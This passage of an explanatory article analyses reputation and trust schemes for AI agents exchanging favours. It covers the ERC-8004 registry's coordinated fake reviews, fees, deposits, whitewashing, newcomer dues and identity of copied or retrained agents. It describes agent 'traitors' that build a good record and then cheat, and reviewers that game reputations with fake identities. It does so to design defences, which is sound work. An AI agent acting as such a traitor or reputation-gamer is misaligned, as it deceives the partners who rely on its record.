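A rule can avoid the theorem by treating some agents differently. If the real laboratory is the only pre-trusted agent, EigenTrust gives every agent in the fake half a score of zero, because no trust flows into that half. But one small favour to an agent in the real half can open a connection, as Larry's did. A rule can also avoid the theorem by measuring trust from the position of whoever is asking. *AgentValve* (2026) takes a related approach, limiting what a group of identities can obtain to the trust that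 honest agents extend to the group, however many identities it contains. Cheng and Friedman showed that certain asymmetric rules resist fake identities. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) set stricter requirements for networks whose members do work for one another.

### ERC-8004, a registry open to everyone

The blockchain registry ERC-8004, in use since 29 January 2026, has no pre-trusted agents. Its design includes an Identity Registry that lists agents, a Reputation Registry that holds reviews, and a Validation Registry for independent checks of agents' work. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of the Validation Registry on the main blockchains by mid-May, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) describes it as not yet meaningfully populated. Anyone who consults ERC-8004 about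 an unfamiliar agent therefore has to rely on reviews.

Anyone with a wallet, or blockchain account, can post a review by sending the agent's number, a value and up to two tags describing what the value measures. The reviewer can also link to a file with evidence, such as a task number or proof of payment, but the registry does not check it. The registry rejects reviews only from the agent's registered owner and operators, who can get around this by sending a little money to a new wallet and posting from there.

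The original design in *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required each agent to authorise a client to leave feedback when it accepted the client's task. A later draft published by Ethereum kept this step and limited scores to between 0 and 100, but acknowledged that fake identities could still inflate an agent's reputation. The registry now in use requires no authorisation. Requiring it would stop strangers from filing false accusations, but an owner could still have its agent authorise the owner's other wallets to leave feedback.

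ERC-8004 has no official score. Whoever consults the registry chooses which reviewers and tags to include, and it returns the average. According to the specification, averages over all reviewers are open to manipulation, and it is up to other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust. Xiong and colleagues report that those services do not exist yet.

Besides registrations, their study covers every review on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, together with the linked files, transaction fees and related payments. To find reviewers that might be linked, they traced each reviewer's wallet to the wallet that first funded it, then traced that wallet in the same way. They flagged reviewers whose wallets traced back to the same source.

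| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered identities | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Identities with a valid file and a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
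| Median fee for posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The second row counts services that agents declare in their files, so the share that would answer a request may be lower. On Base, about 41 per cent of the agents with reviews had not supplied the address of a registration file.

Some of the reviewers flagged for sharing a source of money may be honest. Customers who withdraw funds from the same cryptocurrency exchange may have nothing else in common, and the study describes no step for excluding them. However, the count leaves out wallets that first received money from a smart contract, which is a program on the blockchain. On Base, one operator used such a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction.

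The behaviour of the largest groups also suggests automation. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, about three quarters of all reviews there. The group gave a score of 70 in 73 per cent of its reviews. For agents that also had other reviews, removing the flagged ones lowered the score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. On Ethereum, scores were inflated most for agents with a valid file and a service, the ones clients are most likely to choose. Xiong and colleagues did not establish whether any client lost money as a result.

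*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, by OB-David, examined Ethereum up to 9 June 2026 and found that about 95 per cent of registered agents had no recorded client, while another 4 per cent had exactly one. Most reviews came from ordinary wallets, and registered agents rarely reviewed one another. OB-David concludes that ERC-8004 works as a public list of identities and reviews but has not become a network of trust between agents.

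Readers of that study replied that a sparse record doesn't prove that there is little trust, because agents may deal with each other without recording it on a blockchain. OB-David agrees that the data are significantly limited, because Ethereum's high fees discourage recording, and notes that there is much more feedback on Base. But Xiong and colleagues flagged nine in ten reviewers on Base, so its extra feedback is weak evidence of trust. Registrations are even weaker evidence, because an identity takes no work to create. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin and Chen, 2026) analysed 386,665 identities, more than twice as many as the three blockchains held in mid-May.

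### Checking a registry before relying on it

Someone deciding whether to use a registry can start by sampling its reviews and trying to trace each one to a completed task. Xiong and colleagues found that 98.7 per cent of ERC-8004 reviews on Ethereum, 99.3 per cent on Base and all of those on BNB Smart Chain had neither a payment proof nor a link to a task. Reviewers might have done business without mentioning it, so the researchers also looked for payments of the type that the x402 standard uses. On Base, only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever made such a payment to anyone.

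Claiming proof of payment does not make a review reliable either. On Base, 92.6 per cent of the reviews that claimed such proof came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among reviews without evidence. Many of these payments were real. The researchers matched 669 reviews to transfers, but 668 of the transfers went to a single escrow address that serves many agents, so the transfers did not show which agent had earned the money. A registry should therefore check that the payment went to the agent under review and happened before the review. Even that does not exclude staged help, since an owner can pay its own agent and lose only the fees.

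The next check is whether all scores use the same unit. ERC-8004 accepts ratings out of 5 or 100, yes-or-no answers, response times and revenue in dollars. Filtering by tag does not reliably separate these. Among 19 Ethereum reviews tagged "review", the median was 4, but a quarter of the values were 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100. A registry should fix a scale for each tag, reject values outside it and average only scores with the same tag. The scores would still be opinions about different jobs, so an agent's 90 for code review is weak evidence of how well it does legal searches.

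Without a fixed range, one review can cancel any number of others. The agent with the most reviews had 1,552 with an average of 99.9, and a single value of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Limiting values to 100 makes an attack slower but still possible. To raise an agent's average from m to a target τ, given n existing reviews, an attacker needs

k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

reviews of 100, rounded up. An agent with ten reviews averaging 80 needs ten more to reach 90. Most agents on ERC-8004 have so few reviews that the median one needs only a single extra review, and between 68 and 88 per cent, depending on the blockchain, need five or fewer. Using the median instead of the average would make a few extreme values harmless, although an attacker who posts more than half of the reviews controls the median too. The registry should also count each reviewer only once per agent. On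 Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

Changing a score should cost an attacker more than they can gain from it, so an agent trusted with larger jobs needs stronger protection than one that answers brief questions. On Base, one review costs $0.0027, while the median agent with traceable x402 income had received $0.70, or 259 times as much. At that price, someone could also carry out the attack behind Cheng and Friedman's theorem by copying every review on Base for about $330, plus the fees for registering the fake identities.

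Finally, the evaluator should group reviewers that share an owner, a funder or an unusual pattern of behaviour, remove the suspicious groups and see which reviews remain. The evaluator should ideally repeat this with stricter and looser definitions of "suspicious", because any single definition will include some honest reviewers and miss some cheats. The result can change the choice of scheme. Suppose a registry has reviews for 75 per cent of the agents that ask for help, and removing suspicious reviewers leaves 86.8 per cent of those reviewed agents with no reviews, as it did on Base. Coverage then falls to about 10 per cent, below the 14 per cent needed to sustain help when b = 7 and c = 1.

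### Fees, deposits and verified identity

Charging for reviews makes false scores more expensive to create, but it can also deter honest reviewers. Suppose five false reviews give an agent a score that lets it collect ten favours worth 7 each before complaints stop it. The fraud brings in 70, so each review must cost more than 14 to make it unprofitable. An honest client would have to pay the same fee to review a favour that brought the two parties a joint gain of 6, so honest reviews would disappear before the fee was high enough to prevent the fraud.

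Charging for identities does less harm, if the registry counts only one review per identity. The cheat in this example needs five fake reviewers and pays 14 for each. An honest agent pays once, which comes to 0.14 per favour if it takes part in 100 favours. If it leaves after ten, the fee comes to 1.4 per favour, more than the helper gives up by helping. The fee also falls on honest newcomers and on owners that run many agents for good reasons. Traupman describes a related approach, in which users must do some computing work or pass a CAPTCHA, a test designed to stop programs, before they can open an account. A registry for AI agents can hardly use a test that keeps programs out, and requiring computing work would burden agents in the same way as a fee.

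A deposit is easier on honest reviewers because they get it back. Xiong and colleagues suggest one that the reviewer loses if somebody successfully disputes the review. If disputes catch one false review in five, the deposit in the example must exceed 70, because a cheat expects to lose one deposit in five. Honest reviewers would have to tie up that amount for as long as a dispute is possible. If 1 per cent of them wrongly lost it, the average loss would be 0.7 per review, more than a tenth of the gain from the favour. Somebody also has to judge the disputes, which carries the same risk of corruption as escrow.

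Fake identities also complicate penalties. In *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, Chitra, Penna and Schneider (2025) studied blockchain networks in which the same deposit backs several services. They proved that no penalty rule in these networks can prevent both attacks in which an owner keeps its other identities uninvolved and attacks that use several of its identities together. The proof does not cover deposits for reviews, but a registry has a similar problem. If it penalises only the identity it catches, the owner's other deposits are safe. To penalise the others too, it must know which identities have the same owner.

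When the quality of work is a matter of opinion, a registry can also pay reviewers in a way that rewards honesty. Loiseau explains why paying them to agree does not work. In his example, half of all products are good and half are poor, and customers have a good experience with 85 per cent of the good ones and 45 per cent of the poor ones. A customer who has a bad experience should still expect a 54 per cent chance that the next customer will have a good one, so a customer paid for agreeing with the next would earn more by reporting a good experience.

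A method called peer prediction corrects this by paying each reviewer according to how well its report predicts another reviewer's. From a good report, the registry infers a 71 per cent chance that the other reviewer will report a good experience, and from a bad report it infers a 54 per cent chance. It then scores the first reviewer by the logarithm of the probability it inferred for the other's actual report. After a bad experience, an honest report earns −0.69 on average and a false one −0.76, so a reviewer does better by being honest as long as the other is honest too. (The registry can add a constant to make the payments positive.) But if both always report a good experience, each earns −0.34, whereas two honest reviewers average −0.63. Loiseau considers that outcome less likely, but an owner that runs both reviewers can arrange it.

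Verified identity deals with this problem most directly. If every reviewer must prove which person or company is behind it, the registry can limit each owner's influence, however many wallets or agents that owner has. Xiong and colleagues recommend such a limit, and would extend the ban on reviewing one's own agent to every wallet that shares the owner's funding source. Grouping wallets by funding source needs no documents, but a cheat that knows the rule can fund each wallet by a different route. Document checks are harder to evade, but they take time and money, give the organisation that runs them the power to exclude agents, and create a record of which companies do business with each other.

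Reviewers can be proven to be different people and still write worthless reviews. The forum post *Wash-building in contribution protocols is not a Sybil problem* describes real, separate parties who endorse each other's worthless work. Software can detect a ring of mutual endorsements by its shape, but the post argues that a branching pattern can look exactly like honest collaboration. In one of its tests, a model given only the shape of a network of software projects scored 0.53 at predicting human judgements of the projects' value, where guessing would score 0.50. That is one test of one model, and Maze's researchers did catch colluders, though they did it using information about machines from outside the network of transfers.

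The post concludes that a registry needs evidence from outside the group that might be colluding, such as independent parties using the work. It proposes a bond that contributors get back once outsiders use what they made. For a code review, the evidence could be an unrelated company running the corrected program. Such evidence is scarce for small favours and may take months to appear, and the registry still has to confirm that the company is unrelated.

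## Admitting newcomers and recognising changed agents

Even a registry free of false reviews has no reviews of an agent that has just joined. That agent may be an honest newcomer or a whitewasher, which has rejoined under a new identity to escape a bad record. Helping strangers rewards whitewashing, but refusing them keeps honest newcomers from building a record.

### How much a stranger can take

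Suppose 1,000 partners each give every stranger one free unit of help. If they keep bilateral ledgers, an agent that never repays can take 1,000 units under a single name, because no partner can see what it owes the others. If they share a record, the second partner sees the agent's debt to the first and refuses, so the agent gets only one unit. But if reports arrive late, an agent that asks 50 partners before the first report appears may take 50 units.

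A new name clears the debt under either scheme.

| Names the cheat uses | Units taken from bilateral ledgers | Units taken with a shared record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

With a shared record, the cheat needs 1,000 names to take what one name could take from agents using bilateral ledgers. That is no obstacle if a program can create names instantly and for free. If names have a price, the shared record regains its advantage, because a price just above the value of one unit makes cheating unprofitable. With ledgers, the price would have to be above the value of 1,000 units.

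Each helper can also limit the total it gives to strangers, say to one unit a day. The 1,000 partners together then lose at most 1,000 units a day, however many names the cheat uses. But whitewashers may use up the allowance before an honest newcomer asks.

An agent in debt benefits from changing its name only if strangers are treated better than debtors. eMule removes this incentive by ranking the two equally, but it serves even free-riders when it has spare capacity. A helper that refuses debtors and treats strangers the same way would have to refuse every newcomer.

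### Making newcomers pay their dues

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated how much cooperation can last when agents can take new names whenever they like. In their model, agents pair up at random each period and both can help, with b = 2 and c = 1. After each period, newcomers replace a share α of the agents. Everyone can look up the history of any name.

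Agents with permanent names can sustain help by refusing only those that broke the rules in the previous period. If agents can change names freely, offenders can avoid refusal by doing so. All agents could instead stop helping permanently after any undeserved refusal, but this would be as fragile as contagious punishment.

Friedman and Resnick's solution is to require dues from newcomers. A newcomer must help any established agent it meets, but the established agent refuses to help in return with some probability f. After one period, the newcomer counts as established too. An established agent that breaks the rules has to take a new name and start again as a newcomer.

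In its first period, a newcomer earns f((1 − α)b + αc) less than an established agent. The first term is the help it misses, and the second is the effort that established agents save by refusing newcomers. An agent that breaks the rules saves c now but pays this amount in the next period, if it is still there. Breaking the rules therefore does not pay if

f(1 − α)((1 − α)b + αc) ≥ c

The table gives the lowest f that meets this condition and the share of the total gain from helping that the dues use up. The rows for b = 2 are Friedman and Resnick's results for a large population with very few mistakes, and the rows for b = 7 follow from the same reasoning.

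| b (with c = 1) | Agents leaving each period (α) | How often established agents refuse newcomers (f) | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 58% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 1% | 51% | 0.5% |
| 7 | 10% | 17% | 1.6% |
| 7 | 1% | 15% | 0.1% |

Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where agents occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better than one with dues, in which established agents withhold help from newcomers. Established agents must be better off than newcomers, or they would cheat and rename themselves. Dues create this gap with the least waste, because established agents save effort when newcomers lose help. If newcomers start with small favours and work up to larger ones, nobody gains from the help they miss. A debt limit that starts low and rises over time has the same drawback, but it restricts how much a cheat can take from one helper.

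The simplest way for a new AI agent to pay dues is to help another agent before asking for help itself. Friedman and Resnick describe online traders of playing cards who expected anyone without a reputation to send their card first and trust the other trader to send one back. A new agent could likewise review some code before it asks for a legal search.

### Entry fees and lasting names

An entry fee can replace dues. If the market's operator shares the fees among existing participants, the money stays within the group, but some agents may remain only to collect their share, and agents that leave early may not recover what they paid. If the operator keeps the fees, some honest agents will stay away.

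A single fee high enough to stop wealthy participants from cheating can also keep poor ones out. Friedman and Resnick suppose that wealthy participants value money a hundredth as much as poor ones do. With b = 2 and α at 10 per cent, a wealthy participant gains 1 by cheating and has a 90 per cent chance of remaining in the system and needing a new name, so the fee must exceed 111 to deter it. A poor participant expects to gain only 10 from its whole stay, so it would not join at that price.

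Friedman and Resnick propose instead a name that each participant can obtain only once in each market. A trusted intermediary checks who the participant is and that it has no earlier name there, then uses a blind signature to certify the new name without seeing it. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the letter inside. The intermediary learns that the participant has a name in the market but not which one, unless the participant starts using it so soon that the timing reveals it.

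Agents can then help newcomers with certified names and refuse everyone else. Honest newcomers owe no dues, and nobody compiles the record of business relationships that ordinary document checks create. But the intermediary must decide who counts as one participant, which is hard to settle when the participants are AI agents.

### Three policies for strangers

If new names remain easy to get, helpers need a policy for strangers. Helping a fixed share of them works poorly. In *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, Feldman and Chuang proved that when agents can change names freely, whitewashers defeat tit-for-tat players that help strangers even rarely, because a whitewasher receives as much help as an honest stranger and never gives any.

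In Feldman and Chuang's model, honest agents can win with a shared record, but only if they help fewer than half of all strangers. This threshold depends on half of the agents starting with a good label. Once the whitewashers have gone, the average payoff is proportional to the share of strangers helped, so helping 40 per cent of them yields only 40 per cent of the possible gain. Established agents suffer too, because helpers don't always know their records. The model uses image scoring, and a norm that excuses agents for refusing strangers should lose less.

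Feldman and colleagues compared two fixed policies with one that adapts to how strangers behave. They used the file-sharing simulation described earlier, but free-riders now changed names after every exchange.

| Policy | Private history | Shared history |
|---|---|---|
| Always help strangers | Cooperation fails | Cooperation fails |
| Never help strangers | Cooperation fails | Works if some agents help everyone at the start |
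| Help at the rate at which recent strangers have helped | Much better than never helping | Works until about 10% of players leave each round |

A policy of never helping strangers can work with shared history, because an agent can earn its record by helping someone else. Suppose the laboratory and the law firm both refuse strangers, while a charity's agent helps anyone who asks. The laboratory sees that the charity has helped others, so it helps the charity. The law firm sees this and helps the laboratory. With bilateral ledgers, the law firm would still regard the laboratory as a stranger, and they would never exchange help because each would wait for the other to go first. Even with shared history, the policy fails if no agents help strangers.

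Under the adaptive policy, an agent helps the next stranger with a probability equal to the help that strangers have recently given divided by the help they have recently taken. Each helper stores only this ratio and updates it as if it summarised ten favours. Starting from an even balance, the probability falls to 45 per cent after five strangers in a row have taken help, to 24 per cent after ten and to 8 per cent after twenty. If the sixth stranger gives help instead, the probability rises from 45 to 60 per cent. Two honest strangers can therefore start helping each other even with private history.

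Honest newcomers who arrive during a wave of whitewashing also get little help. The policy gives less protection where requests are quick to send. Each simulated player made one request per round, but a software agent could ask 1,000 helpers within a minute. If each helper had an 8 per cent chance of agreeing, the agent would collect about 80 favours. Helpers can guard against this by adding a daily limit on help to strangers.

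Newcomers also need someone to accept their help. In *A New Approach to Cold Start in Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Networks*, Hosseini and Nematbakhsh (2009) describe a deadlock that arises when agents use the same score to choose a helper and to decide whom to help. Nobody accepts help from a newcomer with the minimum score, so it cannot raise its score, and nobody helps it either. They suggest giving credit to every agent that offers help, even if the requester chooses another.

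To discourage empty offers, the requester sometimes picks an offer at random and penalises the agent if it cannot deliver. If 30 agents make offers and the requester picks at random one time in ten, their formula requires a penalty more than 299 times the credit for making an offer. In their simulation, however, scores could not fall below zero, because an agent could always start again under a new identity. Agents that lied about having files still averaged 50 points, and those that served files badly averaged 90. Honest agents took about 770 rounds to reach 90, so a threshold high enough to exclude the typical cheat would keep newcomers waiting at least that long.

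### Traitors and the length of memory

A traitor is an agent that earns a good record and then exploits it. Its owner may have planned this from the start, or a thief may have taken over its name. To study traitors, Feldman and colleagues let players keep their names when they switched from helping to free-riding. When records covered the whole past, cooperation flourished until one player turned traitor after 600 rounds. Others saw how much it earned and copied it, and cooperation eventually collapsed. When records covered only the recent past, or gave it more weight, players soon detected traitors and cooperation stayed high.

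To see why, suppose an agent gives and takes one favour per round for 600 rounds, then stops giving. The table shows the help it has given as a share of the help it has taken.

| Rounds since it stopped giving | Whole history | Last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 98% | 50% |
| 20 | 97% | 0% |
| 600 | 50% | 0% |

With the long record, the agent can take 600 favours before its ratio falls to half, compared with ten with the short one.

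A short memory also erases the credit of honest agents that are active only occasionally. If records lapse after a set number of days, a cheat can wait until its bad record disappears. Keeping a set number of exchanges, for example the last 20, is better because a cheat can't clear its record by waiting. The count should give large jobs more weight, or a cheat could push one serious failure out of the record by doing 20 trivial favours.

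Shortening a reputation system's memory, however far, cannot stop an agent that needs to cheat only once, on a large job. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, a better reputation brings an agent more business, which increases both what it would lose by cheating and what it could take at once. If the amount it could take grows faster, the temptation to cheat rises with reputation. A long record without cheating is then a poor reason to trust an agent with a job far larger than any it has done before.

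Cheating is also more attractive, other things being equal, if the agent keeps part of its reputation afterwards. Serious misconduct should therefore cut an agent's standing sharply instead of counting as one bad rating among hundreds. Gatta and colleagues also consider deposits. By their formula, an agent that could keep everything entrusted to it and normally earns a 10 per cent fee must deposit about 90 per cent of the job's value to remove the immediate gain from cheating. For most small favours, limiting the size of the job is simpler.

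### Instance, model version, operator or owner

So far, each name has stood for one agent with settled habits. But an AI agent's name can stand for an instance (a single running copy), a model version (the trained language model behind it), an operator (the organisation that configures and runs the agent) or an owner (the person or company it works for). The law firm, for example, may own an agent that a software company operates using a third company's model.

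*AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards, notes that a model stays the same until it is retrained, but instances are short-lived, and thousands may run at once from one configuration. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes giving every instance a globally unique identifier so that others can trace actions to it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) combines an identifier for the agent with one for its owner and a hash of the model, a short code computed from the model's internal numbers. The hash alone cannot identify an agent, because agents built on the same release share it.

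What a record should be attached to depends on its purpose. A ledger records what one party owes another, so it should be attached to whoever benefits from the help. A reputation is used to predict how well an agent will work, which depends largely on the agent's model, instructions and tools. It is also meant to encourage good behaviour, which works only on a party that stands to lose future help.

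| Record attaches to | Effect on a bilateral ledger | Effect on a global reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Credit and debt disappear when the instance stops | Describes one copy exactly, but most copies have little history |
| Model version | Unrelated owners share one balance | Indicates typical skill, but a careless owner loses little |
| Operator | All of a platform's customers share one balance | Honest customers share the blame for dishonest ones |
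| Owner | Balances survive copying and upgrades | The owner cannot escape by switching agents, but good and bad agents share a score |

*Anduin* (2026), a proposed reputation system for agent marketplaces, illustrates the problem with keeping one record per operator. It derives its ratings from payments, so when several agents share a wallet, it merges their histories and its recommendations become less reliable. The paper proposes giving each agent a separate key.

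### Copying an agent

Suppose the software firm owes the law firm's agent 6 hours of computing time, and the law firm makes ten copies of the agent. If every copy inherits the credit, the software firm faces claims for 60 hours. If every copy starts with an empty record, each can collect free help as a stranger, and a cheat could gain as much from 1,000 copies as from the 1,000 names in the first table. All copies should therefore draw on one balance. The law firm can give each copy a spending limit so that a faulty one cannot use up the whole balance.

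Unlike copying credit, copying information about quality creates no new claims. A review of one copy of an agent is evidence about all the copies while they have the same model, instructions and tools. It becomes weaker evidence as the copies accumulate different memories or receive different instructions.

### Replacing the model under the same name

Suppose the law firm's search agent has 500 reviews averaging 95 out of 100, and the firm then switches it to a cheaper model whose searches earn only 60. After 20 more reviews, the overall average is still 94, while the average of the last 20 is 60. Counting only recent reviews therefore helps against unannounced changes of model as well as against traitors. The switch should not change the firm's debts, because its partners helped the firm rather than the model.

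*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers announce material changes to a model, such as further training, and that these changes trigger a new check of the agent's credentials. A registry could also start a new quality score after each announcement. It should keep the old score visible and leave misconduct on the owner's record. Otherwise, owners could whitewash their records by blaming every failure on the previous model.

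If the registry discards everything after each small update, however, no agent will build up much history. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, compare this problem to the ship of Theseus, whose owners gradually replace every plank, and note that psychological continuity alone does not settle how much change an agent can survive. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) offers a more practical approach, a benchmark that tests whether an agent still acts on its declared values and commitments when a different model runs it. The benchmark does not prove who controls the agent, but partners could use similar tests to decide how much of an old record still applies.

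### One owner with a thousand agents

If each of an owner's 1,000 agents has its own record, the owner can let one of them run up debts, discard it and carry on with the other 999. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with twins, Anna and Betty. Anna always gets the blame, but if both twins are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, punishing Anna deters neither. They conclude that penalties should treat agents that share the same goals as a single agent. In an exchange of favours, agents that work for the same owner's benefit should therefore share one record of credit, debt and misconduct.

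Keeping one ledger per owner also makes bilateral ledgers practical in much larger markets. With b = 7 and a 90 per cent chance of another round, ledgers could sustain help among at most 55 agents that pair up at random. A market of 10,000 agents exceeds that limit, but if they belong to 20 owners and each owner keeps one ledger for all its agents, the number that matters is 20. Owners also tend to last longer than their agents, which raises the limit. A shared record becomes more informative too, because a review of any one agent is also evidence about its owner.

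Quality scores should not be pooled across services or model versions. Arbel and colleagues write that owners cannot monitor every decision their agents make, so penalties on owners will not prevent all misconduct. Identifiers for individual instances help an owner find and stop the copy that caused the trouble.

Somebody also has to establish who the owner is. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) notes that a blockchain registration is no evidence that an identity has a distinct operator. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, which AI agents would run and identifiable people would own. Every action on its behalf would carry a digital certificate, so partners could keep one record per company whatever models it used. But if A-corps were cheap to set up, an owner could abandon an indebted one as easily as a whitewasher abandons a name, so partners would need to know who owns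 each one.

Records can also change hands. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) asks whether agents should be able to trade their records in a market for reputation. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by Tadelis in which the chance to sell a good reputation gives departing owners a reason to behave well until they leave. But a buyer may want the reputation only to exploit it, as a traitor would. The Singapore Consensus recommends credentials that expire and that the agent itself cannot transfer, but an owner can still sell the whole agent. After such a sale, the agent's debts should pass to the buyer, and partners should treat the agent as a newcomer until it has helped them under its new owner.

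## Sharing records only part of the way

A helper can choose something between a bilateral ledger and a global reputation, such as consulting its partners' records but nobody else's. Consulting more agents' records lets it recognise more of the agents that ask for help, but also makes it rely on more reports that could be false.

### From tit-for-tat to EigenTrust, one step at a time

Lian and colleagues describe the whole range with a single matrix, M. The entry Mᵢⱼ is the share of the help agent i has received that came from agent j, so each row adds up to 1. An agent that ranks requesters by its own row of M is playing tit-for-tat, because it favours those that have helped it most.

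Multiplying M by itself brings in partners' partners:

(M²)ᵢₖ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ × Mⱼₖ

If j supplied half of i's help and k supplied a tenth of j's, the chain through j adds 0.05 to i's rating of k. M³ uses chains one step longer. At high powers of M, the rows normally become identical, so every agent gives any particular agent the same rating. The result is EigenTrust without its pre-trusted agents.

Suppose the laboratory has received 3 hours of help from the law firm and 1 from a charity. The law firm has received 4 hours from the software firm and 1 from the laboratory. The software firm has received help only from the laboratory, and the charity has received equal amounts from the law firm and the software firm.

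| Whose view | Laboratory | Law firm | Software firm | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, M | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Laboratory, M² | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.725 | 0 |
| Law firm, M | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Law firm, M² | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Everyone, high powers | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The software firm has never helped the laboratory, so under M the laboratory has no reason to review the software firm's code. Under M² it does, because the law firm supplied 0.75 of the help the laboratory received and the software firm supplied 0.8 of the help the law firm received, and multiplying these shares gives 0.6. The chain through the charity adds 0.125. Among these four agents, M covers 7 of the 12 possible pairs of helper and requester, and M² covers the other five.

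Values from different powers of M are not comparable. The laboratory's 0.725 for the software firm is higher than its 0.25 for the charity, even though only the charity has helped it directly. Lian and colleagues therefore sort requesters into tiers. A helper first serves those in its row of M, then those in its row of M², and then everyone else by their EigenTrust scores. Within each tier, it serves requesters with higher values first.

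In a replay of a month of Maze's traffic, adding the second tier raised coverage from about 3 per cent of uploads to about 60 per cent. The replay included only the most popular 0.84 per cent of files, which made up more than 88 per cent of the traffic, and assumed that every copy was always available. Coverage of rarer files could be lower.

The second step also requires little data. Fetching the rows of everyone an average Maze user downloaded from in a day takes less than 32 kilobytes. Going one level further takes about a megabyte, and each level after that takes more.

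To see how cheats would fare, the researchers took download requests from the two weeks after that month and calculated where four users would stand in each uploader's queue.

| User | Conduct | Uploaders asked | Place in the queue compared with EigenTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cindy | Swapped files with a partner to gain points | 9 | About as low at 7, lower at 2 |
| Ingrid | Used spam accounts | 7 | About as low at 5, lower at 1, higher at 1 |
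| Larry | Colluded, but also served a few reputable users | 73 | More than ten times further back at 57, still favoured at 16 |
| Wayne | Served many honest users on his college network | 14 | Higher at 3 |

The uploader that ranked Ingrid higher had downloaded 29 megabytes from her, so it was only reciprocating. Larry lost most of the advantage EigenTrust had given him. Wayne rose in the rankings of two of the three uploaders on his own network and one outsider he had served, but the other outsiders still ranked him low. The researchers picked these four as examples, and none of the four had a chance to adapt to the new rule.

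### Believing a claim only up to the help received

The rows of M contain shares, so they don't show how much help a partner has given. If the laboratory has only ever received one hour of help, the agent that gave it has a value of 1, and that agent's reports determine the laboratory's entire second tier. Maxflow reputation, which Feldman and colleagues propose, limits each claim by the amount of help that the agent making it has given.

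The helper draws an arrow from every agent that gave help to the agent that received it, and labels the arrow with the amount. The maximum flow from j to i is the most that could travel along the arrows from j to i without exceeding any label. Agent i then gives j the reputation

min(maxflow from j to i / maxflow from i to j, 1)

and helps with that probability. Suppose the software firm asks the laboratory for a review, and the records are as follows.

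| Helper | Receiver | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm | Law firm | 8 |
| Law firm | Laboratory | 5 |
| Software firm | Charity | 2 |
| Charity | Laboratory | 3 |
| Laboratory | Software firm | 10 |

Only 5 of the 8 hours that the software firm gave the law firm can flow on to the laboratory. Another 2 arrive through the charity, so the total flow is 7. The flow in the other direction is 10, so the software firm's reputation is 0.7. If the law firm falsely reports 1,000 hours instead of 8, the flow is still 7. If the charity lies too, the flow rises to 8, which is all the help the laboratory has ever received. Ten fake identities that praise one another get nothing, because no help has flowed from any of them to the laboratory.

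Agents may also give conflicting accounts of the same exchange. In Feldman and colleagues' scheme, the helper believes whichever party is closer to it in the graph, and ignores the disputed arrow if both are equally close. A distant agent can still damage the reputation of one even further from the helper, but the damage is limited by how much help the accuser has given and received.

In the simulation where false reports ruined ordinary shared history, free-riders claimed to have received 100 favours from every other free-rider they met. Maxflow reputation kept cooperation high because the free-riders had never helped anyone outside their group.

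The drawback is computing time, which in the worst case grows with the cube of the number of agents, so ten times as many agents could take 1,000 times as long. The researchers therefore used a version with a fixed average amount of computation per lookup. This version sometimes misses a flow that exists, so cooperation declined as the population grew. Cooperation still lasted in larger populations than it did with private history.

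*BarterCast* (Meulpolder, Pouwelse and colleagues, 2008) reduces the work by limiting the length of the chains. The method was built into the file-sharing program Tribler, where each user's client sends others records of its exchanges with the ten users that have uploaded most to it. Clients never pass on records they received from others. In simulations based on traces from a real BitTorrent community, free-riders' download speed fell to half that of sharers within a week. BarterCast subtracts one flow from the other instead of dividing them, so a newcomer starts at zero, and a debtor gains by changing its name because its score is below zero.

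A more serious weakness of maxflow is that a "mole" can give the laboratory real help and then vouch for free-riders. Feldman and colleagues expect moles to give up, because they do all the work and get none of the benefit. But if one owner runs both the mole and the free-riders, that owner does get the benefit. The limit on flow also applies to each requester separately, so a mole that has given 5 hours can vouch for 100 fake identities, and each will appear to have given 5 hours.

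### Using popular agents as intermediaries

Chains can be very short if a few agents deal with a large part of the market. Piatek and colleagues found such agents in BitTorrent. Although few pairs of users met more than once, 97 per cent of the users they observed were connected either directly or through one of the 2,000 most popular of the study's 14 million users.

Their one-hop protocol uses at most one intermediary between helper and requester. Each client has a pair of cryptographic keys and records what it has exchanged with each partner, including help that one of them arranged for the other. If the software firm asks the laboratory for help and they have no history together, they proceed as follows.

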